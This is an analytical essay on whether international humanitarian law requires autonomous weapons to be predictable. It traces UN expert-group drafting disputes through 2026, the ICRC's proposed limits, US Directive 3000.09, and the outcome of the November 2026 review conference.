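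Soldiers may well do things their commander did not foresee, but they can look again before they fire, and the law binds them personally. According to the December draft, humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". If an autonomous weapon comes across an unexpected crowd, the only human judgement may be the one its user made hours earlier, whereas a soldier, who also has legal duties, would make a fresh one.

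These replies do not show that autonomous weapons are always less predictable than the alternatives. A crew that fires mortars into a town it can't see may know less about the likely victims than the user of an anti-radar munition does. The objection is therefore a good reason not to demand perfect foresight only from users of autonomous weapons, but it doesn't justify letting them attack with less foresight than the law requires of a gunner.

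### What counts as one attack

The second premise is harder to defend than it looks, because a user can nearly always forecast something. In the earlier example of a search for fighters in a town, the commander can't know which civilians the recogniser will misidentify as fighters, but can estimate that it will misidentify about 50.

Whether a forecast of the total is enough depends partly on what counts as an attack. When they joined Additional Protocol I, the United Kingdom and several other states declared that they would assess military advantage for an attack as a whole, not for its isolated parts. If releasing 100 drones for six hours is one attack, a forecast for the whole release might be enough to judge proportionality. If every strike is an attack, the user must be able to foresee something about each strike.

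If errors are independent, totals become easier to forecast as the number of strikes grows. Under the broader reading, a commander could therefore meet the requirement by ordering more strikes of a kind that would be too uncertain to order individually. The narrower reading avoids this problem, but it would rule out many weapons that search for targets over a wide area.

Even a perfect forecast of the total would not make the attack in the town lawful. Proportionality concerns harm incidental to an attack on a military target, but this weapon would aim at the 50 civilians themselves. A user who knows this in advance also knows that the weapon can't distinguish civilians from fighters.

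The second premise is therefore more convincing if it means that some combinations rule out a forecast detailed enough for the judgements the law requires than if it means that they rule out any forecast at all.

### Harm that a predictability rule would not prevent

A weapon can also be predictably harmful. Suppose a commander can destroy a radar with a bomb that is certain to kill ten civilians, or with an autonomous munition that has a 90 per cent chance of killing none and a 10 per cent chance of killing five. A rule that simply favoured the more predictable weapon would favour the bomb, even though the munition would kill an average of 0.5 civilians.

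The law already addresses this by also requiring attackers to choose means that avoid or reduce civilian harm. Predictability makes sense as a minimum requirement. Users must be able to forecast each weapon's effects well enough to compare the weapons, and should then choose the weapon expected to do less harm. The munition meets this requirement only if the 90 per cent figure is more than a guess.

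A speaker at an ICRC session in 2024 objected that a focus on predictability may not prevent the worst outcomes. This seems right about deliberate crimes, since an army that wanted to kill civilians would prefer a weapon that did so dependably. The ICRC warned states in August 2026 that autonomous weapons designed to attack people might spread to armed groups, criminals and terrorists, or to police forces, whose use of force must meet the stricter standards of human rights law. Making such weapons more predictable would not reduce these dangers and might attract more buyers.

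A predictability rule for single attacks would also do little to stop two sides' systems from escalating a crisis. These are reasons to have other rules as well. The ICRC itself asks for a separate ban on autonomous weapons that target people, no matter how predictable the weapons are.

### Whether existing law is enough

Hardly anyone disputes the third premise. In a resolution on autonomous weapons, the UN General Assembly reaffirmed that no one may use a weapon if they cannot use it in compliance with humanitarian law. States disagree about whether anything more is needed.

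Russia does not think the law should require predictability. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, its delegate said that existing law fully applies to autonomous weapons and that there are no convincing arguments for additional restrictions. He added that these weapons could significantly reduce harm and that each state should decide how people control them. Austria replied that a "myriad of national approaches" would undermine the law.

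If the three premises are true, Russia is right that existing law already forbids the most unpredictable attacks. But each state then decides for itself which attacks those are, and a state that wants to use a weapon has an incentive to judge it predictable enough. A treaty that restricted certain targets, or the length of a search, would settle some of these cases before a war.

The December draft also shows why governments cannot determine, when they buy a weapon, whether it is predictable enough to be lawful. The draft bans inherently indiscriminate weapons in all circumstances, but its ban on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit depends on "the circumstances of their use". A munition that is lawful over open water could be unlawful over a harbour, so a legal review before purchase can only establish where its use might be lawful.

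Such reviews depend on testing, and in September states argued over the wording on testing. Mexico and Ukraine wanted simulations to be realistic, while the United Kingdom wanted to require them only "when necessary", since other evidence might be enough. The speaker for Utrecht University objected to the chair deleting "variable" before "environments", because the new wording would allow tests in a narrow range of conditions. The deletion could matter a great deal for a trained recogniser, which might pass every test in the desert but fail in snow.

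### Which factors the ICRC's limits cover

Besides its two bans, the ICRC proposes limits on how armed forces use all other autonomous weapons. These limits address the conditions that make prediction difficult, so users would not have to prove a particular level of predictability before each attack.

| Proposed limit | Factor it affects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Target type: only objects that are military by nature | Task | Who is near the target |
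| Duration | Length of the deployment | Anything the user did not know at launch |
| Area | Environment | People and vehicles that enter the area later |
| Scale | Scale of the deployment | Faults shared by separate deployments |
| Situation: for example, only where there are no civilians | Environment | Friendly forces, and civilians nobody knew about |

A limit on duration also limits the area a munition can reach, even if its navigation fails. At 150 kilometres per hour, a munition can get no more than 25 kilometres from its launch point in ten minutes, but it could travel 1,350 kilometres in nine hours.

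None of the five limits concerns the type of system. A weapon that follows written rules and one that relies on a trained recogniser could have the same permitted hour, area and target list, even though the second is harder to predict. The ICRC's proposed ban on unpredictable weapons might exclude a poorly tested recogniser, but someone would first have to decide how much unpredictability is too much.

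Learning during use also falls outside the five limits, though the December draft has a separate clause on it. Under that clause, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly change its "mission parameters", including through real-time machine learning, without human intervention. If "mission parameters" means only the area, the time and the list of targets, a weapon could keep to all of them while its recogniser gradually changed what it classifies as a tank. The clause would have to cover the recogniser as well to prevent this.

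Limits on a mission's duration and area affect encounters with other systems only indirectly, by giving a weapon fewer chances to meet them. They can't stop an enemy from placing decoys inside the permitted area, or two friendly systems from misreading each other within minutes of launch.

The December draft contains most of these limits. It says states are to restrict types of target, duration, area and the number of attacks so that the people responsible can "adequately" anticipate and control the effects, but it gives no figures. It also limits the number of attacks that the weapons can carry out autonomously without making clear whether the limit applies to each weapon or to all of them together. A limit on each weapon would not stop an army from launching 1,000 munitions that attack once each.

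### A national directive and a risk-based approach

The United States regulated its own weapons differently in Directive 3000.09, a defence department policy on autonomy in weapons. The January 2023 version required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it did not ban unpredictable weapons as such. It also required realistic tests to show that a weapon would function as anticipated against an enemy who adapts and takes countermeasures. The weapon had to complete its attacks within a time and area consistent with its commander's intentions. If it couldn't, it had to stop or request further input from an operator.

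The directive dealt with two factors that the ICRC's limits largely miss. It made the enemy's behaviour part of the test, and it required more testing after changes to a weapon. But its requirements on time and area were much looser, because they depended on what the commander intended. A commander who meant a munition to search for nine hours would have met the time requirement, however much the area had changed by then. Senior officials had to approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but the department could waive that review in cases of urgent military need. A government can also rewrite a directive without the agreement that changing a treaty requires.

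Alexander Blanchard and colleagues propose a third approach, based on risk. Assessors would rate how likely a harmful event is and how severe it would be, then combine the ratings in a matrix that shows whether the risk is tolerable. States and other interested groups would set the tolerable level through deliberation. Assessors could then treat two equally unpredictable weapons differently. Uncertainty about which of several empty decoy boats a weapon will sink hardly matters, because the severity is low, but the same uncertainty about which of several buildings it will strike might be intolerable.

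A weakness of this approach is that assessors must estimate likelihood, which is hard to do for an unpredictable weapon. Suppose they believe the chance of a disaster is between one in 100 and one in a million. The matrix could then classify the weapon as intolerable or safe, depending on which end of the range they choose. A cautious rule would require them to use the higher figure until tests justified a lower one. This would give armed forces a reason to test, but they might have to give up some safe weapons.

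### How the word "predictable" left the UN draft

An earlier version of the UN draft required states to ensure that the effects of autonomous weapons were "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for their use. The chair deleted this clause, and Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, then quoted it in a statement to the expert group and asked for its return. Over the following months, the requirement returned to the draft and was then removed again.

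| Version | What it required |
|---|---|
| Earlier draft | Effects that are adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable |
| December 2025 | Effects that those responsible can adequately anticipate and control |
| July 2026 | Predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability in how the weapon operates |
| 3 September 2026 | The disputed terms, with added explanations |
| Report adopted in September 2026 | None of the four terms |

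The UN's disarmament office lists the July and September drafts and the final report (UNODA, 2026). The original clause concerned the weapon's effects, while the ICRC describes the July version as covering how the weapon operates, in particular how it identifies, selects and engages targets. A landmine would pass a test of predictable operation but fail one of predictable effects, so the July draft still needed its separate ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit.

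By 2 September the clause no longer included the word "adequately", and France, Australia, Singapore and Japan wanted it or "sufficiently" put back. The qualifier matters because a strict reader could otherwise conclude that no weapon is lawful, since none is perfectly predictable. Even with it, states have to decide how much predictability is adequate, and Singapore noted that the United Arab Emirates and others kept asking what the standard was.

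Mexico, Peru, Spain and Panama supported the clause. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with increasingly autonomous drones, called the requirement "ordinary common sense", saying that any responsible user would want a reliable and predictable system. Support for such a rule is therefore not limited to countries far from any battlefield, although Ukraine did not say how predictable its own drones are.

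The United Kingdom objected to the vocabulary, saying that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" are widely used technical terms without a distinct legal meaning. Engineers call a system traceable if someone can reconstruct its data and decisions afterwards, but a diplomat might think the word means tracing a strike to the person responsible. The British delegate suggested referring simply to explainability instead, and adding "sufficiently" before "predictable".

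The speaker for Utrecht University suggested avoiding the problem by dropping the labels and stating the substance of each term where it applied. On this view, the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate already requires predictability, the rules on testing require reliability, and a duty to keep operational logs would provide traceability. Armed forces would then know what they have to do. Lawyers would also not have to choose between technical predictability, operational predictability and predictability of effects, which the word "predictability" alone does not distinguish.

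The next day the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, kept the disputed terms and added explanations. He acknowledged, according to the United Nations transcript, that some delegations did not regard them as agreed terms of humanitarian law. The US delegate welcomed much of the draft but wanted to be sure that it did not present anything as a legal principle that was not one.

The group adopted its report by consensus after officially stopping the clock on 4 September. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final version removed all references to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability, as well as references to design and development. Human Rights Watch blames certain states, including Russia and the United States, for weakening the text, but does not identify who objected to predictability.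 Austria also complained that a few delegations had demanded fundamental changes at the last minute.

Part of the predictability requirement remained even though the word was gone. When he presented the report a week later, In den Bosch said that it requires people to be able to understand the use and anticipated effects of these weapons in different circumstances. Human Rights Watch says it also restricts weapons that can't comply with humanitarian law. Neither mentioned what happened to the ban on effects that nobody can anticipate and limit. If that ban remained, the loss of the four terms matters more for developers than for commanders. Commanders would still need a forecast before an attack, but developers would have no explicit duty to build a weapon whose behavior others can predict.

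### The November 2026 conference

The report went to the convention's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva, which ended on Saturday 21 November 2026. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. *A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas* (Opinio Juris, 2026) noted before the September session that Israel, Russia and the United States opposed a binding instrument.

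The conference agreed only to "elaborate" a possible instrument by 2028 and did not commit to making it binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* cites a Swiss broadcaster's report that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate". Anews reports that the expert group can develop an instrument over the two years and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.

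Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding instrument was still open. The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity and again urged states to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons. It also pointed out that 163 states had called for negotiations the month before, in a General Assembly committee. The convention's own talks work by consensus, as AP explains, so any one of the 128 countries that have ratified it can block a rule on predictability.
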